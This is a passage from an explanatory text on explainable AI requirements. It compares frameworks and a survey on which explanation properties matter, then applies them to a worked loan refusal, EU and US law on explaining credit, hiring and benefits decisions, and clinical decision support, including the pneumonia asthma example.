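- *Scalability*: a computer can produce it in a practical time, even for a large model.

Faithfulness applies in every case. The other properties depend on the path through the map. In the worked example, software watches students through a camera to detect cheating. Its impact is surveillance, which calls for intuitiveness. A school considering the software wants to compare the software's decisions with its own experience of cheating, and that purpose adds robustness and verifiability.

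The same map gives different results for other educational software. A program that grades exams affects access to rights or resources, which calls for verifiability and actionability. A program that plans a student's course of study influences behaviour, which calls for actionability. All three programs belong to education, so even in a map that begins with domains, the properties depend more on what a program does to people than on its domain.

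Loans also come under access to resources, so every explanation of the lender's model should be verifiable and actionable. Dana's explanation should also be intuitive because she wants to change the result, and an auditor's should also be scalable because the auditor is checking compliance. The auditor's list therefore includes actionability, although an auditor has no loan to obtain. Krutský and colleagues treat the listed properties as priorities, so the lender could drop actionability for the auditor, but nothing in the map indicates that it should. They built the map from the Act and earlier research and did not test it with users.

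In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) used a list of seventeen properties of explanations to compare three fields of European and partly German law. They concluded that each field requires different properties. Company directors who act on a model's advice have to check that the advice is plausible, people who receive automated decisions have to be able to understand and dispute them, and manufacturers have to find defects in their products.

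The manufacturers' list differs most from the others. It does not require explanations to be complete, short or consistent from one run to the next. A tool that shows only whether a model uses a protected characteristic could still expose a defect, and engineers can run an inconsistent method several times. Fresz and colleagues recommend global explanations or readable models for manufacturers, feature attributions for directors, and attributions together with counterfactuals for affected people.

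Fresz and colleagues derived each list from a task, so the fact that each field of law has its own list doesn't establish that the domain decides. Directors and affected people have similar tasks, since both have to judge a single decision without technical training, and their lists share ten of eleven properties. The remaining difference comes from the law, because directors need explanations they can store as evidence in case someone sues them, while affected people need a procedure for objecting. Fresz and colleagues gave no list for criminal trials because the requirements there depend on the question the court is asking.

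The four maps give quite different answers for Dana:

| Map | Where it starts | What it is based on | What it gives for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Five parties | More than 100 papers | Aims only, mainly fairness, ethical conduct and informed consent |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Three user groups and seven purposes | Research literature | If she wants to change the result: plausible, short, causal, quick and realistic explanations, from a method that works on any model |
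| Krutský and colleagues | Eight high-risk areas and four roles | The AI Act and earlier lists | Faithfulness, verifiability, actionability and intuitiveness |
| Fresz and colleagues | Three fields of law | Legislation, court rulings and research literature | Eleven properties, including correctness, compactness and a way to object |

Both lists drawn from the law include faithfulness, which Fresz and colleagues call correctness, but the list from Hashemi and colleagues does not. This omission is serious because a short and realistic explanation could still give Dana a reason that the model never used.

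### A survey of purposes and applications

These maps are based on reasoning about what people need. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead asked people directly, varying both the purpose of the explanation and the application.

Thirty-five experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, each considered one of five applications: personal investment, loan approval, hiring, medical diagnosis or the prediction of reoffending. Within that application, each expert rated twelve criteria for up to six purposes, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important". The purposes were to improve the model, assess what it can do, make a decision with its help, adjust how it behaves, learn about the subject, and audit the model.

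The ratings varied with the purpose, but the application had no statistically significant effect (F(4, 30) = 1.108, p = 0.371). The F value compares the differences between the five groups of experts with the ordinary variation among individuals. A value close to 1 means the groups differed about as much as expected by chance. The p value means that if the application made no difference, 37% of such surveys would show differences at least this large.

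Liao and colleagues then surveyed 32 people who owned financial assets, using only the investment application and leaving out model improvement. They first taught the participants the criteria with film recommendation examples. The participants responded to changes of purpose much as the experts did. The table shows the combined averages for two purposes, starting with the criterion that gained most in importance when the purpose was auditing.

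| Criterion | What it asks of an explanation | Auditing | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers everything the model uses, or applies to many of its outputs | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Faithfulness | Is true to how the model works | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Translucence | Is open about its own limits | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Stability | Stays consistent for similar cases | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Interactivity | Can answer follow-up questions | 3.93 | 4.06 |
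| Coherence | Agrees with what the reader already knows | 3.27 | 3.43 |
| Uncertainty | Shows how sure the model is | 4.06 | 4.31 |
| Compactness | Gives only necessary information | 2.84 | 3.09 |
| Novelty | Tells the reader something new | 2.73 | 3.18 |
| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Actionability | Helps the reader decide what to do next | 3.34 | 3.97 |
| Personalisation | Fits the reader's needs and preferences | 2.87 | 3.58 |

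An auditor of a lender's model needs a more complete explanation than a loan officer does, because the auditor has to know about everything the model uses, including inputs that rarely matter. The loan officer has to decide about one applicant, and gains more from knowing how certain the model's prediction is.

Faithfulness averaged at least 4.10 for every purpose, and participants also consistently gave high ratings to uncertainty and translucence (whether an explanation makes its limits clear). They seemed most willing to give up some faithfulness when they were learning what a system could do, and they then cared more about explanations that were easy to understand. The lender could therefore put these three properties on everyone's list and choose the others by purpose.

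The two groups disagreed about personalisation, which averaged 3.14 among the experts and 3.88 among the investors. *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) criticises researchers for designing and evaluating explanations without considering what non-technical users need. A lender that asked only its data scientists to choose the properties would risk the same mistake.

### How much the survey can prove

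The survey is better evidence that purpose matters than that domain doesn't matter. It had 35 experts and five applications, or about seven experts per application. The comparison between lending and medicine therefore depended on two very small groups of different people and could easily have missed a real difference. For purposes, the survey could compare each expert's answers with one another, which makes small differences easier to detect. Liao and colleagues also found no significant sign that the application changed the relative importance of the criteria, but that test used the same small groups.

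Liao and colleagues also picked only familiar systems that support high-stakes decisions, so the survey can't show whether people would want the same properties from a music recommender or a self-driving car.

The design may also have exaggerated the effect of purpose. Participants rated the same twelve criteria repeatedly while the purpose changed, and some may have guessed that their answers were supposed to change too. They gave only opinions and didn't use an explanation to audit a model or make a decision, and people may value a property that doesn't help them. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the numbers because the sample was small and the study relied on opinions.

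The reported statistics are also inconsistent. The paper gives the same F value, 3.351, for the effect of purpose on ratings overall and for its effect on the relative importance of the criteria, but the p values don't fit this, so at least one figure must be wrong. The averages are more convincing because two separate groups showed the same pattern. Experts rated completeness at 4.37 for auditing and 3.11 for decision support, and the investors rated it at 4.19 and 3.59.

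The setting may matter more outside high-stakes applications. *"Good" XAI Design*, a study from Georgia Tech, examined how 87 end users responded to recommended properties in everyday scenarios and found that they valued comprehensibility most. Among Liao and colleagues' investors, comprehensibility came fifth, behind faithfulness, uncertainty, translucence and stability. Someone who wonders why an app suggested a song may be happy with an explanation that is easy to read, while someone with savings at risk wants it to be true. But the two studies differed in more than their stakes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

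The Georgia Tech study also found that contrastivity may have negative effects overall. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred instead of another, such as why the lender refused Dana instead of approving her. Yet Fresz and colleagues require contrastivity for both directors and affected people, and Krutský and colleagues say laypeople are known to want it. Agreement among maps is therefore not enough to show that a property will help actual readers.

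### What the domain still adds

Purpose is a better starting point than domain for choosing properties, mainly because people in the same domain want explanations for different reasons. *XAI-Arena* (2026), a framework for assessing explanations, recommends that medical evaluations represent clinicians, patients and hospital decision-makers separately, because their knowledge, responsibilities and needs differ. A single list of properties for medicine would ignore these differences. But the domain still affects what a good explanation looks like.

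The law is the clearest example, because two people with the same purpose may have different rights and duties. A lender can't infer from purpose alone that it must keep a record or provide a procedure for objections. A legal duty applies even if most readers don't care about it.

How quickly people have to act varies both between domains and within them. In manufacturing, the example Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues use in *Explainable AI*, production work often involves time pressure, and someone may need an explanation in real time. Strategic decisions by management can wait, but their effects are so large that explanations are crucial. Dvorak and colleagues suggest judging the need for an explanation by the consequences of mistakes, the time available to react and the reader's prior knowledge, and they believe these criteria apply in any domain. If they are right, the domain is only a rough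 guide to these conditions, and the designer should check them directly.

Expertise affects both what readers can understand and which errors they can catch. Hashemi and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly concludes that a patient does not need urgent heart surgery and gives a false explanation. A doctor might notice the mistake, but the patient may believe it. Even a correct explanation can do harm if it doesn't suit the reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations that didn't suit their readers led people to rely on AI inappropriately, although the underlying evidence was technically correct.

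The kind of data can also change how hard it is to provide a property. The lender's model has four inputs with familiar names, so Dana can understand that her missed payment counted nine points against her, compared with the average applicant. A model that reads X-rays receives thousands of pixels. An attribution can highlight a region of the image, but the doctor may not be able to tell whether the model responded to its shape, its brightness or a mark left by the scanner. Comprehensibility may matter equally in both cases but is much easier to achieve in lending. *XAI-Arena* used tabular data, and it is not yet known whether its results hold for text, time series or mixed data.

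### An order of questions

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) organises the design of explanations around who, what and how. The evidence on purposes and domains supports a longer list of questions to settle before anyone chooses a method:

1. Who needs the explanation?
2. For what purpose?
3. With how much time and knowledge?
4. Under what law?
5. At what cost if the explanation or the decision is wrong?

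For the lender, the answers might look like this:

| | Dana | Loan officer | Financial supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Dispute the refusal | Notice wrong recommendations | Check how the model treats different groups |
| Time and knowledge | Weeks; knows her own finances | Minutes; knows lending | Months; knows statistics and can run the model |
| Law | Any right to reasons or to object | Any duty to check and record the decision | The rules on discrimination |
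| Cost of error | She loses a loan she could have repaid | The lender makes a bad loan or refuses a good borrower | Unlawful treatment of many applicants continues |
| Properties to consider first | Faithfulness, comprehensibility, every input that counted against her, a way to object | Uncertainty, limits of the explanation, ease of understanding | Faithfulness, completeness, stability |

The purpose of an explanation has to be considered separately from its audience, because one person may have several purposes. The counterfactual about £200 of debt may tell Dana all she needs to know to qualify next time, but it leaves out the role of her postcode, which she needs to know about if she wants to dispute the refusal. A lender that plans only for "explanations for applicants" could easily serve one of these purposes and assume it had served both.

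Time and knowledge then limit the form of the explanation. The supervisor can study a long report on the whole model, but the loan officer has other applicants waiting. The lender must also meet its legal duties, even if they make an explanation longer or less convenient. These duties come after purpose because a lender that started with the law might write a notice that satisfies its lawyers but is no use to Dana.

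The more serious the consequences of an error, the stricter the requirements for an explanation should be. Langer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need a deeper understanding when money, relationships, or moral or legal rights are at stake. A lender might accept an approximate explanation for a £50 overdraft but not for a mortgage.

The resulting list is still a prediction about what will help. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* argues that once designers know the purpose, audience and conditions of use, they still have to study how explanations affect people to find out which ones are meaningful. The lender could give loan officers two versions of an explanation, one that shows uncertainty and one that doesn't, mix some known mistakes into the recommendations, and count how many the officers catch with each version. If they catch no more with the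 version that shows uncertainty, the lender should reconsider whether to show it or how to present it.

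## Setting requirements for decisions about people: credit, hiring and public benefits

People who are denied a loan, a job or a benefit may want an explanation to learn the reason, contest the decision or do better next time. They need different information for each purpose, and the law covers some purposes better than others.

### What each purpose needs

To know the reason, Dana needs to know every input that lowered her score, including her postcode. She also needs to know whom the lender compared her with, because an income of £30,000 is low only relative to other people's.

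To contest the refusal, she needs facts she can check. Suppose the missed payment on her file belongs to someone with a similar name. Without that missed payment, she would have scored 113 and got the loan. She can discover the error only if the lender shows her the data it used, and the discovery helps her only if somebody at the lender has the authority to reopen the decision. Alternatively, she might accept the data but dispute the use of postcodes, in which case she needs to know roughly how much they affect the score.

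To do better next time, Dana needs an explanation that identifies changes she can make. Researchers use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to get a different result by their own actions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out that counterfactuals help with this only under certain assumptions. One is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. "Earn £1,000 more" describes a result, and to achieve it Dana might have to take an extra job that requires a car. The extra income would add 2 points to her score, but a £1,500 car loan would take away 15.

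Another assumption is that the model will stay the same. If the lender raises its pass mark to 105 while Dana is paying off her £200 of debt, she will do what the explanation suggested and still be £500 short. The lender could prevent this by promising to honour the counterfactual until a certain date.

An applicant's score can also improve with time. The lender's model counts only payments missed in the past two years, so Dana's score will rise by 15 points once her missed payment is older than that. If that happens next month, waiting is probably her best option. A program that looks for the smallest change to her current inputs could easily fail to suggest waiting.

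### One refusal, three explanations

The lender could send Dana a list of principal reasons, a counterfactual or the formula itself.

The reasons a lender lists depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The official commentary on the American lending rules allows several methods, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, Dana loses 10 points for income, 9 for missed payments, 7 for debts and 5 for her postcode. Suppose that applicants who only just pass, on average, earn £32,000, owe £3,000, have missed 0.8 payments and live in band 4. Their average score is 102. Compared with them, Dana loses 4 points for income, 3 for missed payments and 2 for debts, but gains 5 for her postcode.

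Her postcode is therefore either the fourth reason for the refusal or a point in her favour, depending on the comparison, and both calculations are correct. A lender could choose the second calculation to avoid an argument about postcodes, so a requirement should specify the comparison in advance.

| What Dana receives | To know the reason | To contest the refusal | To do better next time |
|---|---|---|---|
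| "Income, missed payments, debts, postcode" | Good, if she knows the comparison | Partial: she knows what to check, but not what the lender recorded | Poor: no amounts |
| "With £200 less debt, we would have approved you" | Poor: three of the four inputs are missing | Poor: a wrong entry or an objectionable rule stays hidden | Good, if the lender will honour it |
| The points formula and the data the lender used | Good, if she can follow the arithmetic | Good: she can check every entry and see the weight on postcode | Good, but she must work out which changes are feasible |

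The formula works best here because it is short. A lender that uses the boosted-tree model has to provide the same benefits in other ways.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that turns down an application to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender cannot give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason.

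The official commentary adds that the lender must give reasons it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one. But it allows the lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, and suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. American law therefore requires a true reason but doesn't require amounts or advice. These rules help Dana with the first purpose much more than with the other two.

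The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant even if they use complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this applies even if a model is so opaque that the lender itself cannot accurately identify the reasons. In a second circular, the bureau (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders may not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason does not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

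Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But lenders and applicants can no longer cite a current bureau statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. A careful lender should still assume that it doesn't, because the duty has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

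### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made by computer, without real human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

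The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

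In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough, but the company disclosed nothing further. CK went to a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, which asked an expert what the company should have to disclose. The expert proposed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify the answer, the expert also proposed a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

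The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, however complex the calculation is. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

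The statement about £200 of debt is probably not enough, because Dana could not tell from it that the lender used her postcode. A statement that covered all four inputs would be much more likely to be enough. The points formula is simple, so the lender could also send that with a few sentences of explanation.

Whether the explanation is true matters as much as its form. If CK's real profile differed from the one that Dun & Bradstreet sent her, the company must explain the difference. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It treated checking the data as part of a separate right under Article 15, the right to see one's own personal data. Dana should therefore ask for both the explanation and the personal data.

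#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this by generally denying people access to their personal data when access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

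Letting an official examine the calculation is a sensible compromise for formulas that have real commercial value. The official can check whether the explanation matches the calculation, whereas the Wisconsin judges in the COMPAS case never learned how the tool weighed its factors. The applicant may still have to trust the official's conclusion without being able to check it.

#### Limits and proposed changes

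The right covers only automated decisions, so it may not apply if a loan officer seriously reviews Dana's application and makes the decision. The Court limited this exception in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an officer simply follow the score.

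The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, the member states announced their position on amending it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those negotiations produce a new law, the judgment in CK's case remains the standard.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

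Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems (European Commission, *Article 86*). The list includes systems used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

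That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refused Dana after seeing her score, the lender would have to explain how the score affected the decision and what else the officer considered. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't entitle the person to have the decision changed.

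The date when Article 86 starts to apply is not entirely clear. Guides from before the 2026 amendments, such as the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), give 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept that date for most of the Act, as the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The amending text (European Parliament and Council, 2026) does not change Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027.

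Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply yet. On the most natural reading, Dana can't rely on it before 2 December 2027. A lender would be unwise to wait until then to find out how its officers use the scores.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps using an old model without such changes might therefore never have to give Dana an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

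| Rule | When it applies | What the explanation must contain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons that the lender actually used | In force; the bureau has withdrawn its guidance on complex models |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | In force; EU institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR |
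| AI Act Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but the high-risk classification starts on 2 December 2027 |

### A requirement for the lender

None of these laws gives Dana everything she needs for all three purposes. A lender that wanted to serve them all could require every refusal letter to contain:

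1. every input the model used, the value recorded for the applicant and where it came from;
2. the inputs that counted most against the applicant, and the group used for comparison;
3. at least one change the applicant could realistically make, with an amount and a date until which the lender will honour it;
4. what part the model and any loan officer played in the decision;
5. how to reach a reviewer who can change the decision, and by when.

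The first two items serve knowledge, the first and last serve contestation, and the third serves recourse. For Dana, all of this would fit on one page. If the model used 500 inputs, the lender would need to send a short letter and make the full list available on request, which gives lenders a good reason to consider whether they need that many inputs.

### Hiring: few reasons and a moving target

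Job applicants usually learn much less than borrowers do. Employers often send a standard rejection without reasons, and US federal law has no general equivalent of the adverse-action notice for hiring. One exception is that an employer must give an applicant a copy of a background report bought from another company before rejecting them because of it. In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular about algorithmic scores for hiring, but it withdrew it on the same day that it withdrew its guidance on credit.

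Since 2023, New York City has instead required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants that they use the tool. Employers don't have to tell an applicant why the tool gave a low score. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. A job applicant in New York was therefore unlikely to find even this basic information. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tools.

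Recourse is also harder in hiring. Dana's lender can approve everyone who scores 100, but an employer with one vacancy has to reject all but one of the applicants. "With two more years of experience, you would have got the job" may be true against this month's applicants and false against next month's. An employer therefore can't honestly promise that a change will succeed, but it can tell applicants which criteria it used, how it rated them on each, and whether they failed a fixed requirement or lost to someone stronger. These details would let an applicant notice if a program had misread their CV and missed a qualification.

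People who already have work may be better able to use their rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

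### Benefits: the Idaho budget formula

People who claim public benefits often have a stronger right to reasons, because the state makes the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients adequate notice of the reasons, and a hearing, before they stop payments. Events in Idaho show that a right to a hearing is of little use without the reasons.

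Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In 2011 many of these budgets fell. The state told people their new amounts but not why they were lower. People could appeal, but they couldn't tell whether to contest an error in the assessor's record, a supposed change in their needs, or the formula itself.

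Several of them, represented by Idaho lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. Stanley's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), published by the ACLU, reports that the state had called the formula a trade secret, but the court made the state disclose it. The formula was in an Excel spreadsheet.

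Experts could then examine how the state had built the budget tool. According to the ACLU's lawyer, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and implausible entries, and the formula had basic statistical flaws. In 2016 the federal district court ruled that the tool was arbitrary and violated the right to due process. This account comes from the winning side, but the court reached a similar conclusion about the tool's reliability.

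Secrecy and a notice without reasons were enough to keep people from finding the errors in a spreadsheet formula, which is simple compared with a boosted-tree model. An explanation of a benefits decision should therefore be required to include the previous amount, the new amount and the cause of the difference, whether a changed fact about the claimant or a changed rule. If officials can't tell which of these caused the difference, they can't explain the decision.

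### Whether people can use what they are told

Good evidence shows that people can correct wrong data when they see it. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had researchers help 1,001 Americans review their credit reports. About a quarter found mistakes that might affect their credit scores. After disputes, the credit bureaus changed at least one report for about a fifth of the participants, and roughly 5% moved into a better risk category. Ordinary applicants who receive a refusal letter would probably do less well, because they have no researcher to help them.

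Information about a score can also change behaviour a little. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. The lender emailed a randomly chosen group to say they could look up their credit scores, and this group then made fewer late payments than the others. The experiment concerned existing borrowers and a general score, so it offers only indirect support for explaining refusals.

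The evidence for counterfactuals is more mixed. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Each person saw counterfactual explanations, causal explanations of what had led to the decision, or no real explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted better than those with no real explanation, but no better than those who saw causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more.

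A lender that asked customers which of the two they preferred would choose counterfactuals, even though these had improved understanding no more than the alternative. Predicting a system's decisions is also much easier than making a change such as paying off a debt, so the right test for recourse would be to follow refused applicants for a year and count how many made the suggested change, applied again and got the loan. To test contestability, a lender could use the same planted-error test on its refusal letters as on its loan officers' screens.

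### Whether explanations replace good decisions

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argue that a right to an explanation may not be the remedy people need. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right can give people an illusion of control because most lack the time and expertise to use it. Lenders may also prefer this remedy because writing a better explanation letter costs less than building a better model.

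This objection is right about the burden. If a model wrongly refuses 10,000 people, it makes little sense to expect each of them to find the same error. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, also expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

But the objection is much weaker as a reason to do without explanations. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisations, argues that people who don't know why a system decided against them cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in CK's case. Some errors are also visible only to the person concerned. An audit of the lender's model could show that it predicts well on average and still not reveal that a missed payment on an applicant's record was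 somebody else's.

The two kinds of protection work best together. In Idaho, a better notice might have let a claimant correct a mistake in one assessment, but the formula would have kept producing bad budgets for everyone else. Challenging the formula itself required a class action, access to the spreadsheet and expert help. That case began because people's budgets had fallen and nobody would tell them why.

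## Setting requirements for expert decision support: medicine

A clinician needs an explanation before making a decision about a patient, often within minutes and with other patients waiting, whereas Dana gets hers after someone else has made a decision about her. Suppose a model in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's vital signs and warns of imminent cardiac arrest, which the clinician had not suspected. A good explanation would make the clinician more likely to act on the warning if it is right and to dismiss it if it is wrong.

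### What clinicians need at the bedside

The doctor's situation implies several requirements for an explanation. Every model is wrong about some patients, so the doctor needs some sign when the current patient may be one of them. The explanation has to be short, and it should help the doctor decide what to do next, for example by pointing to a falling blood pressure that the doctor can treat. The doctor must also be able to compare it with clinical evidence and with everything else known about the patient.

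Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (*What Clinicians Want*, 2019) interviewed six intensive-care clinicians using this alarm scenario and four emergency clinicians using a similar one about triage scores. All ten wanted to know which clinically relevant inputs a model used, partly so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, as long as they knew where it fell short, such as when it lacked part of a patient's history. They also wanted a certainty score with each prediction. In Liao and colleagues' survey, people also rated uncertainty highest among the criteria for decision support.

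Many of the clinicians worried about alarm fatigue, and some suggested that the system report only high-certainty predictions. The clinicians did not like lists of similar past patients, the kind of explanation that suited the loan officer, when they were under time pressure, but they could see a use for them in diagnosis. The interviewees were a convenience sample who already knew about such tools, so the study is better evidence of what interested clinicians ask for than of what helps them.

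Clinicians elsewhere also worry about errors that are hard to see. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants were concerned that AI systems could present wrong conclusions as if they were highly certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's error usually shows, in a missed examination or an uncertain voice, but an AI may give a wrong answer confidently, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

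A certainty score helps with this only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, of 100 alarms that give an 80% chance of cardiac arrest, about 80 should be followed by an arrest.

Seeing the inputs can also expose an error that a certainty score would not reveal. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2020) describes a simple linear model that displayed the factors behind each prediction. Clinicians could discount a prediction if they saw a wrongly recorded breathing rate. They also knew whether a patient was on breathing support for long-standing sleep apnoea or for acute respiratory failure, which the model could not distinguish. The developers reported these observations but did not measure how many bad decisions the display prevented.

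### What patients, hospitals and regulators need

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that a clinician may have to answer for acting on a prediction, while a patient may want an explanation to give informed consent or dispute a decision. The hospital and the regulator have to judge the system before any particular patient arrives.

| Party | What they must decide | What they most need to know |
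|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to act on this alarm | How certain it is, what drove it and what the model cannot see |
| Patient | Whether to accept a treatment | The options, their risks and what part the model played |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the system, and for which wards | How well it works on patients like theirs, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Device regulator | Whether to allow its sale | Its intended use, the test evidence and the groups it serves badly |

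An explanation of the model may not help the patient much. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss the worry that a system might rank treatments by how long they prolong life even when a patient would rather avoid suffering. They argue that such a patient needs a choice of treatments and an honest discussion of their risks, which the doctor can offer even if the algorithm is opaque.

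A hospital can't rely only on good results from elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A hospital therefore needs to test a system on its own patients more than it needs an account of how the model works.

### What reading the pneumonia model revealed

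Testing a model on a hospital's own patients can, though, fail to reveal a dangerous error. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

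The project had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern, which Lipton used as an example, arose because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Test accuracy couldn't reveal the danger because the test patients had received the same care.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the rule-based model had, not because anyone had read it in the networks. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had thought of. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression, which had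 also learned the asthma rule but let the researchers correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. They used a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

The score is in log odds, so one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. A doctor can see from each curve how much an input adds to the score at every value. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a black-box method, at 0.846.

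The new model had the same asthma pattern, which an expert could remove by setting the asthma term to zero. Its curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients had received earlier or more aggressive treatment. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because rates in that range counted as normal and were recorded as zero.

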